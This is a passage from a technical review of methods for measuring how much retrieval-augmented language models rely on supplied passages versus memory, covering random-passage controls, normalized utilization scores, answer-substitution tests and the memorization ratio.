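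For facts that change, the gain from search can be large. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search raised models' accuracy on claim checks by 27.0 points (Qwen3-8B) to 42.1 points (gpt-oss-120b). The models' closed-book scores were similar, so most of the difference between models arose after they could search. However, these accuracy scores exclude questions the model declined to answer, so if a model declines more often without search, its two scores cover different questions. The raw gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve, so *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) relates it to the gain from ideal evidence.

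### Swapping good passages for bad ones

Better passages do not always produce better answers. In *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the questions' gold paragraphs with distractors, search results that lacked the needed facts. They trained and tested a model at five levels of gold paragraphs, from 20% to 100%.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the yes/no questions in HotpotQA, it rose from 70.9% to 79.8%. On the HotpotQA questions that ask for a phrase from the text, F1 rose from about 30% to about 70%. Yes/no questions leave less room for a passage to improve the score, because a model choosing between only two answers scores high whatever it reads.

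That isn't the whole explanation for StrategyQA, because people answered 87% of a sample of its questions correctly. The model also did better with distractors than with the question alone, and almost as well as with the right evidence. If Liang and colleagues had only removed the paragraphs, they would have seen a drop and could have concluded that the model was using the evidence. It isn't known why the distractors helped, but a model trained with paragraphs in its input may do worse when there are none.

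The best-known result of this kind comes from Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a system for ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for answers of a paragraph or more. For each question, the system retrieved seven passages from Wikipedia and wrote an answer. It reached the top of the public leaderboard. They then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, without retraining the system.

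Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones hardly changed the system's score. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order, was 24.42 with retrieved passages and 24.20 with random ones. This result alone proves little, because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of long answers. An answer that simply repeated the question five times scored 20.0, more than two published retrieval systems. The longest human answer to each question scored 21.2, less than the system, although people preferred human answers to the system's by 68% to 14%.

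Two other checks by Krishna and colleagues are more convincing. In the first, people compared pairs of answers, one written with retrieved passages and the other with random passages. With one setting of the system, they preferred the answer written with retrieved passages in 40% of cases and the one written with random passages in 33%, with the rest tied. With another setting, the figures were 31% and 37%. Differences this small could easily be chance. In the second check, Krishna and colleagues measured the share of nouns and numbers in each answer that appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question. It was 34.4% when the system had seen those passages and 31.7% when it had not.

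So the system was writing almost entirely from memory. Overlap between the training and validation sets made this easier, as annotators found that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. The human answers used for training also had little in common with the retrieved passages, so the system could gain little in training by using them. The leaderboard's combined score did not reveal this reliance on memory. It gave credit for a good answer only if the top retrieved page was also right, but it did not measure whether the answer used that page. Krishna and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting results on long answers also report results with random passages.

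### Irrelevant passages can suppress recall

A random passage does more than take the useful one away. It can stop a model from stating something it knows. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, showed this by first asking each model for facts without a passage and keeping only the ones it got right. They then asked again with one to four irrelevant documents of a similar kind. A question about one person's occupation, for instance, came with text on other occupations. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option. These are the shares of "unknown" answers on questions about single facts, under three instructions:

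| Model | Combine the text with your own knowledge | Trust your own knowledge | First state what you know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

GPT-4o had answered every one of these questions correctly, yet it answered "unknown" to half of them when irrelevant text was present. The last column shows that the facts were still available. The models seem to have treated the documents as the only source of answers, even though the first instruction told them to use their own knowledge too. The "unknown" option made this easier. Only o1, which reasons at length before answering, was nearly unaffected, and today's reasoning models may well behave more like o1 than like GPT-4o.

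Shaier and colleagues found a smaller effect on SciQ, whose questions offered no such option. When given a random passage, their six models changed between 17% and 32% of the answers they had got right without a passage.

The layout of the prompt also affects how much an irrelevant passage lowers accuracy. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, an early language model, on filling in blanks in factual sentences. BERT was right 30.5% of the time with no passage and 63.6% with a relevant one. A passage about a different subject, containing a plausible wrong answer, lowered the score by 0.5 points when a marker separated it from the question and by 12.4 points without the marker. Petroni and colleagues think the marker helped because BERT's training had included judging whether two pieces of text belonged together.

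Random passages can suppress answers that a model knows, which affects how useful gold passages appear. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no passage and 85 with gold passages. With random passages, it answers "unknown" to a third of the 60 questions it knows and scores 40. The gold passages then add 25 points compared with no passage and 45 compared with random passages. The extra 20 points are the answers that the random passages suppressed. Reporting only the second comparison would make the gold passages look nearly twice as useful as they are. It's safer to run all three conditions, because the random-passage condition still controls for the layout of the prompt, unlike the no-passage condition.

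### How to read a drop

A small drop in score is ambiguous, as with Models A and C. On TriviaQA, it is always plausible that the model could answer from memory. A small drop may also come from a metric that can't detect a difference in the answers, as with ROUGE-L on ELI5 and exact match on GPT-4's answers to SQuAD.

A large drop in accuracy when the passage is removed shows that something in it helped, but the model may not have read it carefully. On Who-did-What, removing the passage lowered the accuracy of Kaushik and Lipton's model by 25 points, yet a model given the passage with the wrong question still got 52.2% right. Much of the passage's benefit there comes from supplying a short list of likely names. On some parts of the Children's Book Test, one model did as well with only the last sentence of the story as with all 20.

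Datasets also count some answers as correct when the passage doesn't fully justify them. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, cite a Natural Questions example that asks who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. The passage mentions a character named Michael, played by Ted Danson, but doesn't say that he is the bad guy. "Ted Danson" is correct, and a model without the passage might well miss it. A model that gets it right with the passage may have picked Danson because he was one of the few actors mentioned, or it may have known the plot and needed only a reminder of the name.

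The table below gives the no-passage scores for the main datasets. The Children's Book Test scores come from a model trained for that test, the news question scores come from people, and the rest come from language models of various sizes.

| Dataset | Where the passage comes from | Typical no-passage score | What accuracy with the passage can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The Wikipedia paragraph the question writer was reading | Under 9% by exact match | The model can find an answer stated in a short text | Whether it would follow a text that contradicts its memory |
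| HotpotQA | Several Wikipedia paragraphs | 3–19% | The model found facts it probably couldn't recall | Whether it combined them as the question requires |
| Children's Book Test | The 20 preceding sentences of a story | 51–54% on names and nouns, with ten options | How much the story adds to a good guess | Whether the model read the whole story |
| SciQ | A supporting paragraph | 45–56%, with four options | The model can pick out the option that the paragraph supports | Which source it used on the many questions it already knew |
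| Natural Questions | A Wikipedia page, or a search of Wikipedia | 25–45% | How well the whole system answers real queries | Whether a right answer came from the passage, from general training or from a near-duplicate question |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia and web pages gathered after the questions | 52–75% | How well the whole system answers trivia | Reliance on the passage, since memory alone can supply most of the answers |
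| PopQA | A search of Wikipedia | 18–32% | How much retrieval helps with obscure subjects | Reliance on questions about famous subjects |
| Fresh news (*OKBench*) | The article behind the question | About 10%, for people | The answer very probably came from the article | What the model does when it remembers a different answer |
| ELI5 | A search of Wikipedia | ROUGE-L of 24.2 with random passages, 24.4 with retrieved ones | The answer resembles what people write | Whether the passages made any difference |

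## How much of the evidence's benefit a model recovers

A model's gain from passages depends on how many questions it already answers correctly without them. In the earlier example, models B and C use passages equally well, but the passages add 60 points to B's score and nothing to C's, because C already answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly from memory. A model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, even if it answers every question correctly with the passages. When a large model gains less from passages than a small one, it may simply have had less room to improve.

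Two papers from 2026 deal with this by dividing the gain by the largest possible gain. One calculates that maximum using the model's score on gold passages, and the other using complete certainty in the right answer.

### Running each question four ways

In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Haizhou Xia gives a model the same questions under four conditions:

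- No evidence: the model sees only the question.
- Full context: it sees a long text that contains the evidence among distracting passages.
- Retrieved evidence: it sees a few pieces that a search program picked from that text.
- Oracle evidence: it sees only the gold passages.

Let *S*<sub>no</sub> be the score with no evidence, *S*<sub>oracle</sub> the score with the gold passages alone, and *S<sub>c</sub>* the score in whichever of the other two conditions is of interest. Xia's measure, ONCU (oracle-reference normalized context utilization), is

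$$\text{ONCU}(c) = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

The fraction is 100% when the long or retrieved text helps as much as the gold passages alone, and 0% when it doesn't help at all. It has the same form as the earlier formula for *r*, except that the model's measured score on gold passages replaces the share of passages that are right.

Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 60% on the full text, although one scores 10% without evidence and the other 50%. If gold passages brought both to 90%, the first system would have recovered (60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 62.5% of the available benefit, and the second (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 25%. But if gold passages brought the second system only to 60%, it would have recovered all of the available benefit, even though its full-text score and raw gain would be the same. In another of Xia's examples, two systems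 gain 30 points each, but gold passages would have added 40 points for one and 80 for the other, so they recover 75% and 37.5%.

ONCU measures how much of the evidence's benefit remains when the evidence is harder to find, so a high ONCU does not mean high reliance. For example, a model might be able to answer 40% of the questions from memory and use the passage half of the time, whether the passage comes alone or inside a long text. The simple accuracy formula gives 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70% in both conditions. The model's ONCU is therefore 100%, although it does not use the passage on half of the questions.

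### Results for five open models

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The controlled set has 200 computer-generated questions with texts of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other two are 200 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, both of which require facts from several passages. Each model answered all 900 questions under four conditions, for a total of 18,000 predictions. The search program matched words and kept the three best pieces of each text.

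These are the token F1 scores, with the ONCU values that Xia calculated from them:

| Questions | Model | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Gold only | ONCU, full | ONCU, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 53.8% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 58.3% | 98.1% |
| Controlled | Qwen3-14B | 0.8% | 52.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 53.5% | 99.4% |
| Controlled | Gemma3-12B | 0.0% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 99.0% | 51.5% | 84.2% |
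| Controlled | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 72.9% | 93.0% | 100% | 76.0% | 93.8% |
| Controlled | Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 2.2% | 62.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1% | 73.3% | 59.0% | 76.7% | 90.6% | 63.9% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 30.1% | 68.9% | 55.8% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| HotpotQA | Gemma3-12B | 29.1% | 66.8% | 56.1% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| HotpotQA | Llama3.1-8B | 28.2% | 64.9% | 55.2% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 56.8% |
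| HotpotQA | Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 35.2% | 74.4% | 59.2% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 53.9% |

The ONCU columns can't be calculated exactly from the F1 columns, because Xia computes ONCU within groups of similar questions and then averages over the groups.

Every model did much better with three retrieved pieces than with the full text on the controlled questions, but did better with the full text on HotpotQA. The search program explains much of the HotpotQA result, because its three pieces contained all the necessary facts for only 54% of the questions. On the rest, the model had to answer from incomplete evidence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the search program found all the facts for 37% of the questions, and the full text again gave higher scores.

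Better retrieval narrowed the gap with the full text. When Xia supplied 16 pieces and combined word matching with search by meaning, the share of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence rose to 80.5%, though almost half of the passages supplied were distractors. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 59.0% to 66.3%, still below its 73.3% with the full text. Xia then added a second model to rerank the search results. With the best of seven settings, Llama3.1-8B reached 65.7%, slightly above its full-text score of 64.9%, and Gemma3-12B came within 0.3 points of its own full-text score. The full text's advantage on HotpotQA therefore comes mostly from weak retrieval.

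*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found a difference in the same direction in newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.2. On about 200 questions, models answered more accurately from a long text containing the right article and 20 distractors than from retrieved passages. But the comparison favours the long text, because it contained only 21 articles, while the retriever had to search all 609 in the collection.

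### When gold evidence adds nothing

ONCU is meaningless when gold passages don't raise the score, because its denominator is then zero or negative. Models A and C score 80% with or without gold passages, so their ONCU is undefined, although C uses the passages and A ignores them.

Xia drops groups of questions where this happens. On the controlled questions, which can't be answered from memory, no model lost more than one of the 134 groups. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B lost 9 of 38 groups, and Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B lost 10 each. These were all groups of comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. On its dropped groups, Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.8% both with no evidence and with gold evidence. A comparison question often names both possible answers, which makes it easier to answer from memory or by guessing.

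The dropped groups were also tiny. Qwen2.5-14B's nine dropped groups had 13 questions in total, so a single answer could decide whether a group counted. The sample of 500 HotpotQA questions had 46 groups, and only three of this model's were dropped. Its full-text F1 was 73.3% in both samples, but its ONCU fell from 90.6% to 84.5%. The score evidently depends on how the experimenter groups the questions. In the reranking test, Xia calculated ONCU for each question separately, and between 38% and 42% of the HotpotQA questions dropped out.

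Like the earlier estimate of *r*, ONCU is unstable when its denominator is small and positive. Xia therefore also reports a version that gives more weight to groups with larger denominators, and plain F1 on all the questions. On HotpotQA, both are higher with the full text than with the three retrieved pieces, so that finding doesn't depend on which groups remain.

ONCU can also exceed 100%. On the controlled questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 97.5% with retrieved pieces and 90.3% with gold passages alone, possibly because the pieces included useful neighbouring sentences. Xia's averages count values above 100% as 100% and negative values as zero. This keeps extreme values from dominating, but it introduces a bias. If a text adds nothing, chance will put some groups above zero and others below, and raising the negative ones to zero leaves a positive average.

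### Long texts or truncated texts

To see how length affects ONCU, Xia gave three of the models 3,200 more generated questions, with texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The generator divided each text into ten equal segments and put the evidence in the middle of one of them. The last column below, which is a calculation and not one of Xia's results, gives the share of the ten positions that a model would see if it had only about the last 4,900 tokens.

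| Length of text | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | Positions in the last 4,900 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 99.9% | 98.0% | 79.1% | 100% |
| 8,000 tokens | 59.9% | 61.8% | 54.3% | 60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 30.1% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 30% |
| 32,000 tokens | 16.3% | 15.0% | 15.7% | 10–20% |

Beyond 8,000 tokens, ONCU roughly halves each time the length doubles. In the longest texts, Qwen3-14B's ONCU was 0% when the evidence was in any of the first eight segments, 50.4% when it was in the ninth and 100% when it was in the last. The other two models showed nearly the same pattern. Xia interprets this as a collapse in the models' ability to use evidence in long texts.

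The same numbers would appear if the software had cut off the beginning of each text. If it kept only about the last 4,900 tokens, the evidence would remain at six of the ten positions in an 8,000-token text and at three in a 16,000-token text. In a 32,000-token text, evidence in the last segment would remain and evidence in the ninth would fall almost exactly on the cut, which fits the scores of about 50% there. A model that merely struggled with long texts would probably find the evidence in the first eight segments at least occasionally.

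Such a cut could easily go unnoticed. Xia ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. It limits each prompt to a context window, a maximum number of tokens. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages without giving an error when a prompt exceeds the window. Ollama's *Context length* lists default windows of 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory. A 4,000-token window would be consistent with Xia's results if the generated texts were somewhat shorter than labeled.

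To guard against truncation, Xia set an explicit context window of 32,768 tokens and left the 32,000-token texts out of the comparison of all five models, because instructions could push them over the limit. If the setting took effect, truncation can't explain the drop between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. But the paper doesn't report how many tokens the models processed, so readers can't confirm that the setting worked.

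Xia also notes that the two Qwen models recovered practically all of the benefit from retrieved pieces, however long the original text was. This shows that they could answer the questions, but it doesn't rule out truncation, because three short pieces would fit in any of these windows.

Another of Xia's tests provides better evidence. It used 240 synthetic questions adapted from the long-context benchmark RULER, with texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Given the full text, Qwen2.5-14B scored 77.1% by exact match and Qwen3-14B scored 75.8%, averaged over the four lengths. If the models had seen only the last 4,900 tokens, they would have scored around 50% on questions that needed a single fact from a random place, and less on those that needed several. Ollama therefore probably didn't cut the texts in that test, unless the facts happened to come late. But a separate script ran it, so Ollama may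 still have cut the texts in the length test. The scores do make it less likely that the models themselves caused the collapse in the length test, although that test also had misleading passages that could have made it harder.

The same doubt applies to the full-text scores on the controlled questions in the first table. If the three lengths were equally common, the same cut would limit ONCU there to about 63%, and four of the five models scored between 51% and 63%. Llama3.1-8B scored 76.0%, which is too high if the cut applied equally to all five. The HotpotQA scores are less doubtful, because that dataset normally supplies only ten paragraphs with a question, and the models' scores with the full text were within 13 points of their scores with gold passages alone.

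### Measuring changes in probability

F1 and exact match score only the answer a model gives. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can also measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer, whether or not it gives that answer. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) uses these probabilities to define normalized context utilization (NCU).

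Let *Q* be the question, *C* the passage and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>m</sub>* the tokens of the reference answer. For each token, the model gives a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are already in place. The average of the logarithms, with the sign reversed, measures the model's uncertainty about the answer before and after it sees the passage:

$$S_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, Q) \qquad S_{\text{post}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, Q, C)$$

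Either quantity is zero when the model is certain of the reference answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. NCU is the share of the original uncertainty that the passage removes:

$$\text{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{prior}} - S_{\text{post}}}{S_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small number *ε*, for example 0.00001, prevents division by zero. As in Xia's averages, negative values count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

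Suppose a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 10% to 80%. *S*<sub>prior</sub> is 2.30 and *S*<sub>post</sub> is 0.22, so NCU is 0.90. If the model had started at 50%, *S*<sub>prior</sub> would be 0.69, and reaching the same 80% would give an NCU of 0.68.

This measure can detect when a passage makes a model more confident without changing its answer, which exact match would miss. But some of the added confidence may reflect only the passage's wording. A model that would have answered "Peking" from memory becomes more confident in "Beijing" when given a passage that uses that name, even though both names refer to the same city.

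Or used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Besides the question alone and the gold passage, there was a version with the gold passage in the middle of irrelevant text, and one in which a program had replaced the answer with an invented one. The percentages show how often the original answer counted as a success:

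| Model | No passage | Gold passage | Gold passage in irrelevant text | Altered passage | NCU | NCU before limiting to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.6% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 33.1% | 0.864 | −74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.9% | 91.8% | 91.7% | 42.5% | 0.868 | −20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 47.1% | 0.777 | −7,779 |

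Or concludes from the NCU values that small models are about as good as large ones at taking a stated answer from a passage, which is plausible for short answers in gold passages. Its other conclusion, that larger models override passages more often, has weaker support. It is based on the two models in the bottom rows, which gave the original answer more often on altered passages.

### Do larger models override passages more?

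The first problem is how Or defines success. The model succeeds whenever the average probability per token of the original answer, calculated from the average logarithm, is above 5%. This is much easier than giving the answer. Suppose the answer is a three-token name, and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.1% and each later token 99% once the earlier ones are in place. The average is the cube root of 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 10%, so the name counts as a success even though the model would produce it only about once in a thousand tries.

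The no-passage scores suggest that this happens often. Closed-book accuracy normally rises with model size, but the smallest Qwen model scores 53.6% and the largest, with 48 times as many parameters, scores only 55.9%. In Fan and colleagues' tests on the same three datasets, Llama-3.2-3B, which is twice as large as the smallest Qwen model, averaged at most 38% by exact match.

On altered passages, a success shows only that the original answer kept some probability. A model that gives the substitute a probability of 90% and the original 6% would still count as overriding the passage. A failure doesn't show that the model followed the passage, because it may have preferred a third answer. Yet Or treats the remaining 65% to 67% of cases for the two smaller Qwen models as following the passage.

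Models that know more answers also have more opportunities to override a passage. A rough correction is to divide the success rate on altered passages by the rate with no passage. The result is 65% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 64% for the 7B version, and 76% for both the 72B version and GPT-4o-mini, so the difference between those last two disappears. The rise from 7B to 72B remains and is too large to be chance with 3,000 questions. But there is no rise from 1.5B to 7B, so the claim about size rests on one comparison within one model family. Or also ran the 72B model in a compressed form, and suggests that large models may recognise invented names as fake.

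### What happens when a model is already certain

The last column of the table shows how the denominator problem affects NCU. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 99.99% without a passage, so *S*<sub>prior</sub> is 0.0001. If a passage lowers that probability to 50%, *S*<sub>post</sub> is 0.69 and NCU before limiting is about −6,300. A few such questions can determine the average for the whole test. According to Or, this effect explains GPT-4o-mini's −7,779.

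Limiting NCU to values between 0 and 1 removes the extreme numbers, but a passage that makes a model much less certain then counts the same as one that has no effect. When a model is already almost certain, tiny changes in probability can still move its NCU most of the way between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini's lower average of 0.777 may therefore come partly from how often it was certain before it saw the passage.

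Or also found that the passage made the right answer less likely in 9.8% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These counts avoid the small denominators, but a model that already gives the right answer a probability near 1 has much more room to lower it than to raise it, so they still aren't a fair comparison of how well the two models read.

GPT-4o-mini's row may not be comparable with the others, because the paper doesn't explain how it handled any missing probabilities for reference answers. Anyone can calculate the probability of a chosen answer with an open model such as Qwen. OpenAI's interface, as described in its *Using logprobs* (2023), returns probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates and a few of the likeliest alternatives at each position. If the model begins a different answer, the probabilities for the reference answer may be missing.

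According to Or, GPT-4o-mini may resist passages partly because of alignment training, the tuning that makes a model helpful and safe. One commercial model can't show this, because its size, design and training data are unpublished and could all affect the result. The three Qwen models don't help, because all are instruction-tuned. The missing experiment, as Or notes, is to compare a model before and after such tuning. Pandere and colleagues came closest by comparing three small models before and after instruction tuning, with mixed results.

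## Changing the answer in the passage

In the earlier example, only altered passages could separate model A, which ignores passages, from model C, which reads them. Longpre and colleagues turned such alterations into a procedure that a program can run over a whole dataset:

1. Select the questions whose answer is a named entity. Software that recognises names in text keeps answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and discards the rest.
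2. Replace every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another entity. The question stays the same.
3. Ask the model each question with the original passage, and keep only the questions it gets right by exact match.
4. Ask those questions again with the altered passage, and sort the new answers into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else, called "other".

They chose the substitutes in four ways. The table shows how each changes a passage that answers "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and gives human ratings of 80 to 100 Natural Questions items per row. Graders judged whether the new name fitted the sentence grammatically, then highlighted the words that answered the question. A passage counts as correct if the graders highlighted the intended answer.

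| Type | Source of the substitute | In place of "Saint Peter" | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type, with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | – |
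| None | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

Corpus substitution is the main test, and later work mostly uses it. Alias substitution is a control because it changes the wording without creating a conflict. Type swaps are meant to produce nonsense, so their fluency is low.

Human raters found the substitute answer in only 82% of the corpus-altered passages, so a model's failure to give it is sometimes due to a flawed passage. One passage, for example, referred to "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States.

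### The memorization ratio

Let *p<sub>o</sub>* be the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and *p<sub>s</sub>* the share on which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio is 0% if the model never gives the original answer and 100% if it never gives the substitute. Gupta and Gupta's measure of reliance has the same form, with the passage's answers in the numerator.

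The formula excludes "other" answers. Suppose that on 100 questions, model D gives 20 original answers and 80 substitutes, while model E gives 10 original answers, 40 substitutes and 50 others. Both have a memorization ratio of 20%, but D gives the passage's answer twice as often as E, and E gives neither the original answer nor the substitute on half of the questions it had just answered correctly.

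*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) reports a real case in which a model given 50 altered passages per question gave the original answer 1.1% of the time, the substitute 50.4% and some other answer 48.5%. The ratio is 1.1 / (1.1 + 50.4) = 2.1%, which looks like nearly perfect use of the passages, even though almost half the answers were neither the original nor the substitute. With a single altered passage, the same model gave the substitute 82.0% of the time and had a ratio of 0.4%. The substitute rate therefore differed by more than 30 points between the two conditions, while the ratio differed by only 1.7 points. The two conditions keep slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap in the substitute rate.

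Step 3 causes a different problem. It keeps questions that the model answers correctly with the original passage, whether or not the model can also answer them from memory. Suppose 100 questions pass this filter, and the model can answer 30 of them from memory. When the passage is changed, the model gives the original answer to 15 of those 30 questions and the substitute to the other 85. The ratio is 15%, although the model answered from memory in half of the cases where its memory conflicted with the passage. A low ratio can therefore mean that a model follows passages or that it can answer few of the questions from memory. Rates that count only the questions a model can answer closed-book avoid this ambiguity.

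### What the "other" answers are

Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers for each type of substitution. For corpus substitution, the model had invented 19 of the 40, and these appeared nowhere in the passage. Seven were unrelated words from the passage, five were correct answers that the dataset didn't list, and five were variants of the substitute. Three were variants of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and one fitted none of these groups.

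Many of the invented answers seem to result from an implausible substitute in the passage. For example, a model was asked what "el pollo loco" means and given a passage altered to say that it means "Chile". It answered "the oiled bird". The correct answer is "the crazy chicken", so the model apparently didn't use the passage's answer and only partly recalled the correct one.

Strict matching therefore inflates the "other" group by about a fifth but hardly affects the ratio. In one of their tests on Natural Questions, the model gave 17% original answers, 47% substitutes and 36% others. If the variants were as common there as in the sample, moving them to their proper groups would raise the ratio only from 27% to 28%. Strict matching affects the control more. With alias substitution, at least 15% of answers were "other", but 16 of the 40 the researchers read were the original answer in different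 words.

A model judge could catch such variants, but it may also reject correct substitutes. When Lee and colleagues tested model judges, replacing the reference answers on Natural Questions at random lowered Llama-3.3-70B's grading accuracy by 33.4 points, while replacing them with plausible wrong answers lowered it by 3.5. Corpus substitution is also random, so the larger drop is the relevant one. If a judge accepted all 20 original answers but rejected 20 of 60 substitutes, the memorization ratio would rise from 25% to 33%.

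### What the first experiments found

The models in the 2021 experiments differ a lot from today's chat models. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model, on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, with one retrieved passage per question. Much of what these models had memorized was therefore answers from the fine-tuning data.

The model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Both models gave the original answer most often on questions from their own training set, and much less often on questions whose answers had not appeared in that set.

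Larger models had higher ratios. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for the T5 version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion. Larger models may rely more on memory, or they may have memorized more answers. The filter in step 3 can't separate the two explanations.

The ratio also depended on the quality of the retriever used in training. It rose when the researchers trained readers on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. The accuracy formula would predict this, since a reader gains little in training from passages that are usually unhelpful. The ratio was lowest when the readers were trained on gold passages.

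They also tested an extractive reader, a model that can answer only by selecting words from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer in the text. Still, at least 15% of its answers were "other", and on NewsQA 27% were. So substitution disrupts even a reader that can't write an answer from memory, and failing to give the substitute isn't always a sign of memorization.

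On questions like those in training, the model adopted a substitute name more often when the name was more famous. When a word or name replaced a number or date, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. Relying on memory is sensible in that case, but the ratio counts it the same as ignoring a valid correction.

### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues then tried to reduce memorization by adding altered passages to the training data. For each retrieved passage that contained the answer, they added a copy with the answer replaced by a corpus substitute, which enlarged the training set by about a quarter. The table compares readers trained without and with these copies. The exact match scores are for unaltered passages.

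| Test questions | *M<sub>R</sub>*, without | *M<sub>R</sub>*, with | EM, without | EM, with | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% | −6.0 |
| Natural Questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% | +1.5 |
| Natural Questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% | +7.1 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% | +4.4 |

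(The paper prints the first change as −5.0, but its own scores differ by 6.0.)

The ratio falls almost to zero in every row, while accuracy falls in one row and rises in three, so accuracy and reliance are different quantities. The accuracy formula explains why they can move differently. The reader had memorised many answers to the training questions, so it lost accuracy there when it relied less on memory. Memory was almost no help on questions with unseen answers, so the reader lost almost nothing on those.

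The difference between the two quantities is even clearer in the third row. The ratio there started at only 1.5%, so the reader can't have gained 7.1 points just by dropping memorised answers. A gain in accuracy has to come from questions the reader used to get wrong, and the ratio covers only questions it already gets right with the original passage. The altered passages probably also made the reader better at finding answers in text.

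Such training doesn't always pay off, as Goyal and colleagues' loss of accuracy on SQuAD showed.

### One answer from the passage and one from memory

A model that always answers from the passage makes no use of its memory. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) tried to keep both sources in *DisentQA* by training a model to give two answers to each question, one labelled as coming from the passage and the other from memory.

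They built four kinds of training example from Natural Questions. In each, the memory answer was the original one. The passage answer depended on the text supplied:

- With the original passage, it was the original answer.
- With a corpus-altered passage, it was the substitute.
- With no passage or a random one, it was "unanswerable".

They tested T5 with 11 billion parameters on 1,365 questions. A model trained only on original passages scored 79.3% on original passages and 66.8% on altered ones, where the substituted answer counted as correct. The fully trained two-answer model scored 78.1% and 84.9%. Reliance on the passage therefore rose by 18 points, while accuracy on original passages fell by one. A model trained on the same examples to give only the passage answer did equally well, so the improvement came from the examples and not from the second answer.

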